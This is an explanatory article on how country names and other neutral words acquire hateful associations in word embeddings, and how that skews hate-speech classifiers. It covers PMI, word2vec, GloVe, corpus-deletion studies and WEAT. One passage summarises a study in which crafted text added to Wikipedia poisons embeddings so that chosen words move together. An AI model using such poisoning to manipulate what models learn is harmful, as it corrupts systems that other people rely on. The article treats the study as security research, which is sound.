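# How neutral words acquire hateful associations in word embeddings, and what this does to hate-speech detection

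## Word embeddings and hate-speech classifiers: the basics

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in language software. The software learns these numbers by going through a large collection of sentences and adjusting each word's list according to the words that appear nearby. Large language models depend on representations of this kind, as do most hate-speech classifiers, the programs that platforms and researchers use to find hateful posts.

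The name of a country appears in recipes, cricket reports and family histories, but also in hateful posts. If the hateful posts make up enough of the training text, the name's embedding can drift towards the embeddings of openly hostile words. A classifier may then flag an ordinary sentence such as "My grandmother grew up in Pakistan" as hateful.

### Words and their neighbours

The idea behind word embeddings dates from the 1950s, when several linguists, among them Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, proposed the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that appear in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The textbook chapter *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with *ongchoi*, a word most English speakers have never seen. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces, will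 guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar sentences. The guess is about right, since ongchoi is water spinach.

Harris's own claim was narrower than the slogan. Sahlgren (2008) points out in *The distributional hypothesis* that Harris wrote about differences, arguing that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their surroundings will often differ. That leaves open what kind of similarity in meaning similar surroundings indicate. Simple models based on words' surroundings cannot tell synonyms from opposites, since people use *hot* and *cold* in much the same sentences. Likewise, if the numbers for a nationality's name lie close to those for a slur, the two words had similar surroundings in the training text, but they do not necessarily mean the same thing.

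Sahlgren also distinguishes words that occur together, such as *hermetically* and *sealed*, from words that share neighbours because one can replace the other, such as *hungry* and *thirsty* in "the wolf is hungry". A nationality and a slur for the same people can be related in both ways, because a hostile writer may put them side by side in one post or use one in place of the other across many posts.

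The number of words the software considers on either side of a word affects whether the words it rates most similar are the same kind of thing or only share a topic. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment on *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words on each side, the most similar words were other fictional schools. With five words on each side, they were *Dumbledore*, *Malfoy* and *half-blood*, which belong to the same topic but are not schools.

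### Vectors, cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

The simplest embedding is a row of counts. Take every occurrence of *cherry* in Wikipedia and count how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* appear within a few words of it; then do the same for other words. Jurafsky and Martin give these figures:

| Word | *pie* nearby | *data* nearby | *computer* nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
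| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from a common starting point. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 for arrows with the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Raw counts are never negative, so they give values between 0 and 1. For *cherry* and *information*, the top is 40,716 and the lengths are about 442 and 5,188, which gives 0.018. For *digital* and *information*, the result is 0.996.

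Dividing by the lengths keeps common words from looking similar to everything just because their counts are large. *Strawberry* has a much shorter arrow than *cherry*, but the cosine between them, computed from these three counts, is above 0.999.

A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own. In one set of embeddings, the nearest neighbours of *frog* are *frogs*, *toad*, *litoria*, *leptodactylidae*, *rana*, *lizard* and *eleutherodactylus*, which are mostly names for frogs and toads. Researchers often use such lists to show what a word has become associated with. The lists are easy to read, but they are also easy to over-interpret because a bare list gives the order of the neighbours without their distances.

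Practical systems replace the long rows of counts with shorter vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. word2vec, a widely used method from 2013, starts by giving every word a random vector. When it reaches *apricot* in the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", it moves the vector for *apricot* a little closer to the one that represents *jam* as a neighbour, and a little further from those of a few randomly chosen words, such as *Tolstoy*. It repeats this over the whole collection. GloVe, a method from 2014, instead computes vectors from statistics on how often words occur together across the whole collection. Neither method needs human-labelled data. The individual numbers in a vector have no clear meaning, so nobody can remove a hostile association from the vector for *Pakistan* by deleting a single number.

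### Two meanings of "context"

"Context" can mean all the passages in which a word appeared while the software was learning, or the one sentence in which the word appears in a new post the software is processing. Confusing the two leads to mistakes in arguments about neutral words, so it helps to call the first "training contexts" and the second "the current sentence".

word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings. The training contexts fix one vector per word, and after that the current sentence changes nothing: *bank* gets the same numbers beside a river as beside a mortgage. A contextual embedding is a fresh vector for each occurrence, which a model such as BERT (2019) computes from the whole current sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, reproduce a map of BERT's vectors for *die* in many English and German sentences. The verb, the singular of *dice* and the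 German article fall into separate clusters.

Contextual embeddings can still carry hateful associations when the sentence is harmless. BERT computes a word's vector from the current sentence, but it uses parameters learned from about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. During training, the software hid or altered some of the words, and BERT had to predict the originals. Associations from the training text can therefore survive in the parameters, and how far the current sentence overrides them has to be measured.

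In the final layer of BERT and similar models, nearly all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, so even two randomly chosen words can have a cosine close to 1. A cosine of 0.9 between two of these vectors is therefore not comparable to a cosine of 0.9 between two static vectors. Researchers usually correct for this first, for instance by subtracting the average vector and dividing each dimension by its standard deviation.

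### From a post to a flag

Most hate-speech detectors learn from examples that people have labelled, as Yin and Zubiaga (2021) note in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*. The classifier splits a post into words or pieces of words, obtains a vector for each, and combines these into one vector for the whole post. It then multiplies that vector by weights learned from the labelled examples and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.

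The plainest way to combine the vectors is to average them. Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues (2017) used an average of GloVe vectors as a baseline in *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets*. With a simple linear classifier on top, the arithmetic shows how a single word can do damage. If $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the vectors of the $n$ words and $w$ holds the weights, then before the conversion to a score the classifier computes (leaving out a constant)

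$$w\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w\cdot v_i$$

Each word's contribution can be outweighed or diluted by the other words, but not changed by them. A country name whose vector points in the "hateful" direction raises the total in every sentence, and raises it more in a sentence of six words than in one of thirty. In BERT-style classifiers, the effect of one word can depend on the rest. These classifiers usually use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, which the model computes from all the words together.

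A score is not yet a decision. Someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.5 or 0.8, above which the system flags a post. A low threshold catches more hate and also flags more harmless posts. Here is an invented test on 1,000 posts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| *Harmless posts that name one particular country* | *15* | *35* | *50* |

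The posts in the last row are also counted in the row above it. The 45 harmless posts that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 20 hateful posts that it missed are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. Here it is 45 out of 900, or 5%. This overall rate doesn't show that the classifier flags 15 of the 50 harmless posts that name the country, or 30%, but only about 3.5% of all the other harmless posts.

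*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem as a shift in scores. Suppose a classifier scores every post about some group too high. If the shift is small, a single threshold may still separate hateful from harmless posts for everyone. If it is larger, harmless posts about the group score as high as hateful posts about other things, and the threshold that suits the rest of the data produces false positives for the group. A downward shift makes the classifier miss real attacks on the group.

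### Slurs, identity terms and neutral terms

A slur is a word conventionally used to insult people as members of a group. Philosophers usually contrast it with a neutral counterpart that picks out the same people without the insult, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* entry starts from this contrast. The philosopher Lauren Ashwell argues that some gendered slurs have no neutral counterpart, so a definition of slurs should not require one. But the contrast works well enough for ethnic and national slurs, which matter most for country names.

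A neutral term is a word whose meaning expresses no hostility, such as *Pakistan* or *banana*. An identity term is a neutral term that names a group of people, such as *Muslim*, *gay* or *Mexican*. A country name refers to a place or a state, but people often use it to talk about the inhabitants, so in practice it is similar to an identity term.

A word can be neutral on its own and still appear in hateful sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes "Arabs out of France" among its examples of speech that countries have punished or tried to punish as hateful. The phrase contains an identity term and a country name but no slur. A classifier that ignored every neutral term would lose the information about who the target is. Some writers also use neutral words as code. Yin and Zubiaga mention *Skype*, *Google* and *banana*, which have a hateful meaning in some posts. Embeddings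 trained on general text do not capture that use, so classifiers can easily miss such posts.

Researchers, including those who build datasets, disagree about what counts as hate speech. Yin and Zubiaga define it as speech that attacks or promotes hate towards a group, or an individual member of one, because of some aspect of identity. Other definitions start from the harm the speech causes, the kind of words it contains or the dignity of the target. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 hate-speech datasets. They found no reported definition for 23, a borrowed one for 71 and an original one for 41.

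Definitions of hate speech differ in whether they name nationality as a protected characteristic. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) compares many definitions, including one from 2018 that lists nationality and one from 2012 that gives only ethnic origin, religion, gender and sexual orientation as examples. Badjatiya and colleagues put "a country" first in their list of groups that hateful tweets target. A post that abuses a whole country could therefore be hateful under one set of guidelines and merely offensive under another.

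The other disagreement is about people who repeat a slur without meaning it as an insult. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compares the definitions of hate speech in four English datasets. One excludes texts that report or reject hate, and another states no position. A third leaves the decision to context and exempts quoted lyrics and use within the group, while the fourth counts reclaimed slurs and replies to hate as non-hateful. A false positive in one dataset may therefore be a correct flag in another, which makes their error rates hard to compare. *xList-Hate* (2026) adds that classifiers often learn shortcuts that work only on the dataset they were trained on.

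### How a neutral word becomes suspect

Neutral words can acquire hateful associations by two routes, which can operate together. One is pre-training, which needs no labels and happens before the classifier learns anything about hate speech. Its word vectors or language model learn from a huge body of ordinary text, and if a country name often appears there among insults, those contexts can shape its representation. The GloVe vectors that Badjatiya and colleagues used came from two billion tweets, far more than anyone could read and label.

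Word vectors can acquire associations from labelled data during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on labelled examples of one task. Badjatiya and colleagues used about 16,000 labelled tweets, 1,972 of them labelled "racist" and 3,383 "sexist". Training their networks also adjusted the word vectors to fit these labels, and the nearest neighbours of *pakistan* changed from mostly places to words such as *terrorism*. They also trained versions that began with random vectors instead of pre-trained ones, so any association in those vectors had to come from the labelled tweets.

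A classifier can learn to associate identity terms with toxicity even when its training labels are correct. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes a team that built a classifier for toxic comments, a broader category than hate speech, and checked its labels for accuracy. Users still found that it wrongly flagged non-toxic comments that contained identity terms. A second check showed that most of the training comments with terms for race, religion and gender were toxic and correctly labelled. The model had learned from these examples to connect the terms with toxicity.

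How researchers collect examples can worsen this kind of skew. Wang and colleagues found that 73 of their 135 datasets used keyword searches to select posts. If the keywords favour hostile posts about a group, the dataset will contain few ordinary, friendly or factual sentences that mention it.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, people now most often use language models by giving them written instructions, or prompts, rather than by fine-tuning them. A moderator can prompt a model to judge posts without a labelled hate-speech dataset, but the model still has whatever associations it acquired in its earlier training.

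## How appearing beside slurs moves a neutral word's vector

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words appear near each other and how often, so any hostility in a country name's vector must come from those counts. We can use the way the models compute vectors from text to estimate roughly how much hateful writing it takes to move a name's vector, and to explain why some writing that isn't hateful moves it in the same direction.

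### From sentences to counts

The software moves a window over the text and lists each word with its neighbours. In "The embassy of Pakistan in London reopened", a window of two words on each side pairs *Pakistan* with *embassy*, *of*, *in* and *London*. The list doesn't record which word came first or what the sentence claimed.

Close neighbours count for more than distant ones. *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (2016) describes how word2vec draws a random window size for each word, from one up to a chosen maximum. Words right beside the name therefore enter the list more often than words farther away. GloVe keeps a fixed window and weights a neighbour $d$ words away by $1/d$.

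Raw counts say little by themselves, since *of* appears beside almost every country name. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the count with what chance would produce:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\ln\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

Here $\#(w,c)$ is the number of pairs that join word $w$ to neighbour $c$, $\#(w)$ is the number that contain $w$, $\#(c)$ is the number that contain $c$, and $|D|$ is the total number of pairs.

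In an invented collection of 1,000,000 word pairs, a country name appears in 1,000 and a slur in 2,000. If words were paired at random, the slur would be the neighbour in 0.2% of the name's pairs, or 2 pairs. If the text actually contains 40, that is 20 times the chance rate, and the PMI is ln 20, about 3.0.

Those 40 pairs are only 4% of the name's total. The other 960 may come from cricket reports and recipes, but the name's PMI with the slur is still 3.0, because the slur is rare and chance would predict few pairs between them. A common word such as *people* might have 50,000 pairs, so chance would predict 50 with the name, and 40 would give a slightly negative PMI.

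Ordinary text dilutes the association, but slowly. If new, slur-free text about the country doubled its total to 2,000 pairs, the number of pairings with slurs expected by chance would rise from 2 to 4, and the PMI would drop from 3.0 to 2.3.

### From counts to vectors

The best-understood version of word2vec is skip-gram with negative sampling, the procedure behind the earlier *apricot jam* example. It gives each word two vectors, a word vector for when it is at the centre of the window and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. For each real pair of centre word and neighbour, training raises the dot product $x$ of the centre word's word vector and the neighbour's context vector, and lowers it for $k$ false pairs with randomly drawn neighbours. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the dot product into an estimated probability that the pair is real.

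In the example, the text supplies the pair of name and slur 40 times. The random draws supply it too, at the chance rate of 2 for each round of draws, so with $k=5$ it turns up as a false pair about 10 times. Each real pair pulls the dot product up with a force of $1-\sigma(x)$, and each false one pushes it down with a force of $\sigma(x)$. The two sides balance when

$$40\,(1-\sigma(x))=10\,\sigma(x)$$

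which gives $\sigma(x)=0.8$ and $x=\ln 4$, about 1.39. The 0.8 is simply the share of real pairs, 40 out of 50.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked this out for every pair at once. If the vectors have enough dimensions, training is at its optimum when

$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\ln k$$

For the name and the slur, that is 3.0 minus ln 5 (1.61), or the same 1.39. Because of the subtraction, the dot product is above zero only if the pair occurs more than five times as often as chance predicts, which here means more than 10 occurrences.

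word2vec never writes down a table of PMI values, but the result is equivalent to factorising one, which means finding two smaller tables whose product reproduces the large one. In Levy and Goldberg's own tests on English Wikipedia, the vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the full table would have about 36 billion cells. With 500 numbers per vector, the two smaller tables together have about 190 million. An exact fit is out of the question. Training accepts errors and is stricter about frequent pairs than about rare ones; *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) writes the whole method as a least-squares fit whose weights grow with the count. Levy and Goldberg found that with $k=5$ the trained vectors missed the theoretical optimum by 39% at 100 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000. So the 1.39 is a target, and real vectors get more or less close to it.

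According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), embedding models of this kind learn the top eigenmodes of a matrix very close to the PMI table. An eigenmode is a pattern of co-occurrence across the vocabulary, and the top ones account for most of the table. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) adds that extra dimensions bring in progressively finer patterns. If so, short vectors may well lose a link between a single name and a single slur, but they are more likely to keep a broader pattern, such as many groups being insulted in the same terms.

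GloVe starts from the counts themselves. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, fit the vectors so that

$$w_i\cdot \tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j\approx\ln X_{ij}$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the weighted count for the two words, and $b_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ are single numbers that the software learns for each word. That looks different from PMI but comes to nearly the same thing. *Why So Down?* (2019) cites the observation that these learned numbers closely follow the logarithm of how often each word occurs. Subtracting both words' log frequencies from their log joint count gives PMI, apart from a constant.

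GloVe also gives rare word pairs less weight. A pair with a count of 100 or more gets full weight, and a pair with a smaller count $X$ gets $(X/100)^{3/4}$. With 40 co-occurrences, the name and slur would get a weight of about 0.5. With only one, they would get about 0.03, so one stray post has very little effect on the vector of a common name.

Pennington and colleagues used *ice* and *steam* to explain the idea behind their method. In a collection of six billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as likely. For *water*, which goes with both, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, the ratios were 1.36 and 0.96. Neighbours that two words share do little to separate their vectors. Two country names both appear near *capital* and *embassy*, but an insult that people use mostly about one of the countries pushes the names'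 vectors apart.

### Approaching a slur without appearing beside it

The 1.39 in the example relates the name's word vector to the slur's *context* vector. Nearest-neighbour lists compare word vectors with each other, which Levy and Goldberg's formula does not cover. They said they knew of no formal proof that the method gives similar words similar vectors, though the intuition is strong and the vectors behave that way in practice.

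Sahlgren distinguishes between words that occur together and words that share neighbours, usually called first-order and second-order association. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of *horrible* and *terrible*, which people rarely use side by side. *Terrible* ranks only 3,675th by PMI with *horrible*, but in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia it is among the three words nearest to *horrible*, with a cosine of 0.8.

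A country name can approach a slur in the same way. Suppose there are only four contexts, and each entry in this invented table is a PMI value, with negative values set to zero:

| | *deport* | *filthy* | *capital* | *embassy* | Cosine with the slur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Country name, before | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Country name, after | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.44 |

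At first the name and the slur have no contexts in common, and their cosine is 0. Then hostile posts about the country begin to appear, and the name turns up near *deport* about seven times as often as chance predicts (a PMI of 2) and near *filthy* nearly three times as often (a PMI of 1). The cosine becomes

$$\frac{3\cdot2+3\cdot1}{\sqrt{18}\,\sqrt{23}}\approx0.44$$

None of the new posts has to contain the slur. The country's name also keeps its ordinary contexts, which the example leaves at 3 for simplicity. The cosine similarity between its old and new vectors is 0.88, so its nearest neighbours would still be other countries, and someone who checked only a short list of them might see no change.

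How much direct co-occurrence and shared contexts each affect similarity depends on the method. Word2vec discards its context vectors after training, while GloVe by default adds each word's context vector to its word vector. The dot product of two GloVe vectors therefore reflects direct co-occurrence as well as shared contexts. Schuster and colleagues tested this on 250,000 pairs of common words. In GloVe, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.47 with a measure of direct co-occurrence, 0.53 with a measure of shared contexts, and 0.56 with the two combined. In skip-gram word2vec, the correlations were 0.21 for direct co-occurrence and 0.47 for shared contexts.

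When a name appears right beside a slur, word2vec pulls the name's word vector towards the slur's context vector. It does the same to every other word that often appears beside the slur, and many of those words are insults, because abusive posts tend to string insults together. The name's vector therefore moves closer to the vectors of those words, and if they include other slurs, it ends up near slurs.

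The chain can be longer still. Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, discuss *Party* and *Government* in a British text collection. *Communist* often describes the first and rarely the second, so the two nouns share few neighbours. But *Communist* and *British* both appear before words like *authorities*, which links the nouns at one remove. To test whether word2vec picks up such links, the researchers generated artificial data in which they controlled every overlap. They made groups of ten invented words and gave each word a thousand sampled neighbours. The average cosines within each group were:

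| What the words in the group had in common | PMI table | Skip-gram word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| The same neighbours | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Different neighbours, which had neighbours in common | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing at either step | 0.00 | 0.21 |

In the PMI table, words without a common neighbour are unrelated, but word2vec gave them nearly identical vectors if their neighbours were similar to each other. The middle row scores higher than the top row only because the researchers built the top group so that its shared neighbours had nothing in common with one another. When they added that overlap, word2vec's cosine rose to 1.00 there too. Real text never has such perfect overlaps, so these results show that the effect exists, but not how large it is for actual words. For example, one set of posts could pair a country name with *invading* and another could pair a slur with *swarming*, and the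 vectors for the name and the slur could still move closer if *invading* and *swarming* both often appear beside *border*.

Deleting the posts in which a name and a slur appear together probably won't fully remove the association between them. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, try to explain a similar problem with analogies. In good embeddings, the vector for *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*, even after someone removes every direct pairing of masculine words with their feminine counterparts from the text collection. Korchinski and colleagues propose a model in which a word has a set of attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects how often the word appears with all the others. Deleting a few pairs therefore leaves the same pattern in thousands of remaining ones. Hostility towards a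 nationality probably also affects how often its name appears with many other words, though their tests did not include it.

### Abuse, reporting and denial look alike

If an abusive post, a court report that quotes it and a teacher's advice never to use the slur all put the country name within a few words of the slur, each adds the same amount to the count for that pair. The word *not* is treated like any other neighbour, and because it appears near almost everything, its PMI with any particular name is close to zero.

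The three texts differ in the other words near the name. A court report also adds entries for *charged*, *magistrate* and *sentenced* to the name's row. A name that appears mainly in reports about racism will therefore get a different vector from one that appears mainly in abuse, even if both have the same PMI with the slur. But the reports don't cancel the slur's entry, so a name that often appears in them can still move towards the general subject of hate.

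In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) estimated how much each *New York Times* article contributed to the association of science words with men and arts words with women. An article headlined "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" described how women in the field get less pay and recognition. Yet it had the second-largest estimated effect of all the articles that weakened the association, presumably because it repeatedly put words for women near *astronomy*. In the same way, an article deploring insults against a nation can strengthen the link between the nation's name and the insults.

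A few articles had the opposite effect from what their content would suggest. A guide to events on Long Island strengthened the association between science and men, even though it mentioned an astronomy evening with a group called Woman in Science.

### Why rare names move more easily

A rarer country name might appear in only 10 of the collection's 1,000,000 pairs. By chance, 0.02 of those would be expected to include the slur. A single pair with the slur is 50 times that, which gives a PMI of 3.9, higher than the common name's PMI from 40 such pairs. One post, or one quotation in a news story, can therefore produce what looks like a stronger association.

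Practitioners have long known about this weakness of PMI, and the embedding methods partly counteract it. GloVe does so directly through its weights. word2vec's training gives less weight to errors on infrequent pairs. It also draws false neighbours in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, so rare words appear as false neighbours more often than their frequency alone would dictate, which lowers their scores.

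Rare words are even less stable. When Brunet and colleagues deleted sets of articles and retrained, the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for about 83% of the variation in how far its relative position shifted. The most influential articles in their gender test often contained *astronomy* or *hers*, the rarest words in their respective lists. The name of a small country or little-known ethnic group is therefore probably easier to move than *India*.

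Frequency can also produce an apparent association where none exists. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia at random five times and trained embeddings on the shuffled text. Shuffling preserved each word's frequency but removed its meaningful neighbours, so any gender association left in the vectors had to be spurious. Common words were still closer to male words on average, in both GloVe and word2vec. This is probably because *he* appears 11.8 million times in the collection and *she* only 3.5 million. A comparable score computed directly from PMI did not vary with frequency in this way.

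Valentini and colleagues expect the same distortion with other word lists whenever the words differ in frequency. Slurs are far rarer than most of the friendly words they might be compared with, and people write about some countries far more often than others. A difference in how similar two countries' names are to a set of slurs, measured by cosine, may therefore have nothing to do with hostile writing.

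### Taking text out and putting text in

The arithmetic predicts that changing the text should change the vectors, and by how much. Two groups of researchers tested this from opposite directions.

Brunet and colleagues studied how removing articles from the training text changes associations between words, using about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They measured these associations with an effect size that compares average cosines between groups of words and is zero if there is no difference. For science and arts words against male and female words, it was 1.14 in GloVe. Retraining once for every article would have taken far too long, so they calculated how each article's removal would change the co-occurrence counts and used this to approximate the change in the vectors and the effect size. To check the predictions, they deleted the articles with the largest predicted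 effects and trained new embeddings from several random starting points. Across two text collections and two tests, the predictions accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the actual changes.

Deleting the 1,000 articles that contributed most, or 0.07% of the collection, reversed the direction of the association in GloVe. They also trained word2vec on the collection without the 10,000 articles that mattered most for GloVe. The effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11, although those articles were only 0.7% of the total. Six random sets of 10,000 articles made no significant difference in GloVe. The embeddings solved analogies about as well as before, so the deletions had not simply damaged them. (The word2vec version in this experiment predicts a word from its neighbours, whereas Levy and Goldberg's formula is for skip-gram, which works the other way round. The result suggests that the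 exact recipe matters little.)

The second test comes closer to hostility than the gender test does. It compared how close musical instruments and weapons are to pleasant words, such as *love* and *peace*, and to unpleasant ones, such as *filth*, *hatred*, *abuse* and *kill*. In the newspaper collection, instruments were initially more closely associated with the pleasant words than weapons were, with an effect size of 1.32, and the predictions were as accurate as for gender. The method doesn't depend on what the words mean, so documents should give a nationality an unpleasant association in the same way, through the counts. But the percentages don't show that 0.7% of hateful text is enough to give a country's name such an association, or that removing 0.7% would undo it. Brunet and colleagues deliberately chose the articles with the greatest influence, and a few rare test words made some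 of that influence unusually large.

The experiment also confirms on real text that indirect associations matter. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related words. The researchers compared their method with a simpler one that selected articles by their effect on a PMI table. In a smaller collection, the Simple English Wikipedia, deleting the ten articles found with the simpler method reduced the gender effect by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten found with their own method.

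A gentler intervention had a smaller effect. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021) kept all the documents in the Simple English Wikipedia but gave less weight to those that strengthened an association and more to those that weakened it. The effect size fell from 0.577 to 0.461 for gender and from 1.04 to 0.964 for instruments and weapons. These figures are approximate because McGovern adjusted the existing vectors without retraining. The starting values are also hard to reconcile with the 0.957 and 0.108 that Brunet and colleagues measured on a collection with exactly the same number of documents and words. The direction of the change is believable, but the figures are weak evidence of its size.

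Schuster and colleagues put text in. They were studying a security problem, namely whether an outsider who can edit a public source such as Wikipedia can control what words mean to the software that learns from it. They picked 100 pairs of words at random from the 100,000 most common and, for each pair, added a small amount of text to a full copy of Wikipedia in order to move one word towards the other. Then they trained new embeddings:

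| | Median rank among the other word's neighbours, before | After | Pairs in the top ten, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 192,073 | 2 | 72 of 100 |
| Skip-gram word2vec | 182,550 | 37 | 35 of 100 |

A rank around 190,000 is about halfway down a vocabulary of 400,000 words, as expected for two unrelated words. The added text alone produced the association. This rules out the objection that embeddings only reveal a deeper similarity between words, which the surrounding text reflects.

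The study is limited as evidence about hate speech because the researchers computed the added text to be as effective as possible. The same amount of ordinary abuse would presumably move a name's vector much less, though there may be much more of it, and it tends to repeat the same few words. Neither Schuster and colleagues nor Brunet and colleagues used slurs or the names of nationalities, so their studies show how the mechanism works but do not measure how far it has moved the vector of any country's name.

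### Whether training exaggerates the associations in the text

If a name has a certain association with slurs in the text, its vector might reproduce that association faithfully, or it might make it stronger. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found a way to compare the two, again for gender. The factorisation formula makes it possible to calculate, from the counts alone, how strongly a word's vector would lean towards male or female words if the fit were perfect. They compared this figure with the lean of the actual vectors, which they trained with skip-gram word2vec on Wikipedia. The averages, ignoring direction, were:

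| Group of words | Number of words | Expected from the counts | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random, such as *ballpark* | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Stereotyped, such as *nurse* | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Gendered by definition, such as *queen* | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |

On average, training did not increase the association for the random words, which represent most of the vocabulary. It increased the association by nearly 80% for the stereotyped words and more than doubled it for words like *queen*.

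Individual words varied a lot around these averages. *Nurse* leaned more towards female words, rising from 0.190 to 1.047, while *doctor*, also on the stereotyped list, fell from 0.135 to 0.059. Among the random words, *ballpark* lost most of its association, while that of *hormonal* grew. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute such changes among the random words to errors in the fit.

They attribute the increase to second-order association. With only a few hundred dimensions, the vectors cannot reproduce every PMI value, and words that share many neighbours end up closer together than their direct co-occurrence would justify. This process puts *Toronto* and *Melbourne* close together, which is usually what people want from an embedding, but it also strengthens a stereotype in the case of *nurse*.

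The size of the effect calls for caution for two reasons. The calculation needs two constants that the researchers could only estimate, so values from the counts and the vectors may be on slightly different scales. That can't explain the contrast between the groups, because the same constants apply to all of them. The choice of words is a bigger concern. The stereotyped words came from an earlier list of biased analogies, and researchers had drawn attention to such analogies because they hold in embeddings. Words noticed for a strong association in one set of vectors are likely to show one in another.

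Under the proposed mechanism, the name of a frequently insulted nationality may behave like *nurse*, since it shares many neighbours with slurs and with the names of other groups that people insult in similar terms. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected their results to extend to other kinds of association, but they measured only gender and left the others to later work.

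## Measuring how hostile a word's associations are

To find out whether a nationality's name has moved towards slurs in the way *nurse* moved towards female words, researchers need to measure how hostile its associations are. Most existing measures capture something slightly different. Some measure valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a word's associations are, and others measure closeness to swear words. A country's name can score as unpleasant because people write about its wars and earthquakes, even if nobody insults its inhabitants.

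### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is modelled on a psychological experiment. In the Implicit Association Test of 1998, people sort words as fast as they can, and they are much quicker to label flowers pleasant and insects unpleasant than the reverse. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced WEAT, which replaces the reaction times with cosine similarities.

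The test needs a set of embeddings and four lists of words. Two lists, $X$ and $Y$, contain the target words, such as the names of flowers and insects. The other two, $A$ and $B$, contain attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word $w$ gets a score:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

This is the single-word form of WEAT, and it applies directly to a country name. If an invented country's name has an average cosine of 0.10 with the pleasant words and 0.18 with the unpleasant ones, its score is −0.08.

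The full test compares two groups of targets. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) gives the effect size as

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std\,dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose two countries in $X$ score 0.06 and 0.02, and two in $Y$ score 0.00 and −0.08. The group averages are 0.04 and −0.04, and the standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.051, so $d$ is 0.08/0.051, or about 1.57. The maximum possible $d$ is 2. The p-value is the fraction of all possible splits of the target words into two equal sets that produce a larger difference than the original split.

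Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied this to GloVe vectors for web text, using the word lists from the psychological studies:

| Which group is closer to "pleasant" | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers rather than insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments rather than weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American rather than African American first names | 1.17 | 1.41 |

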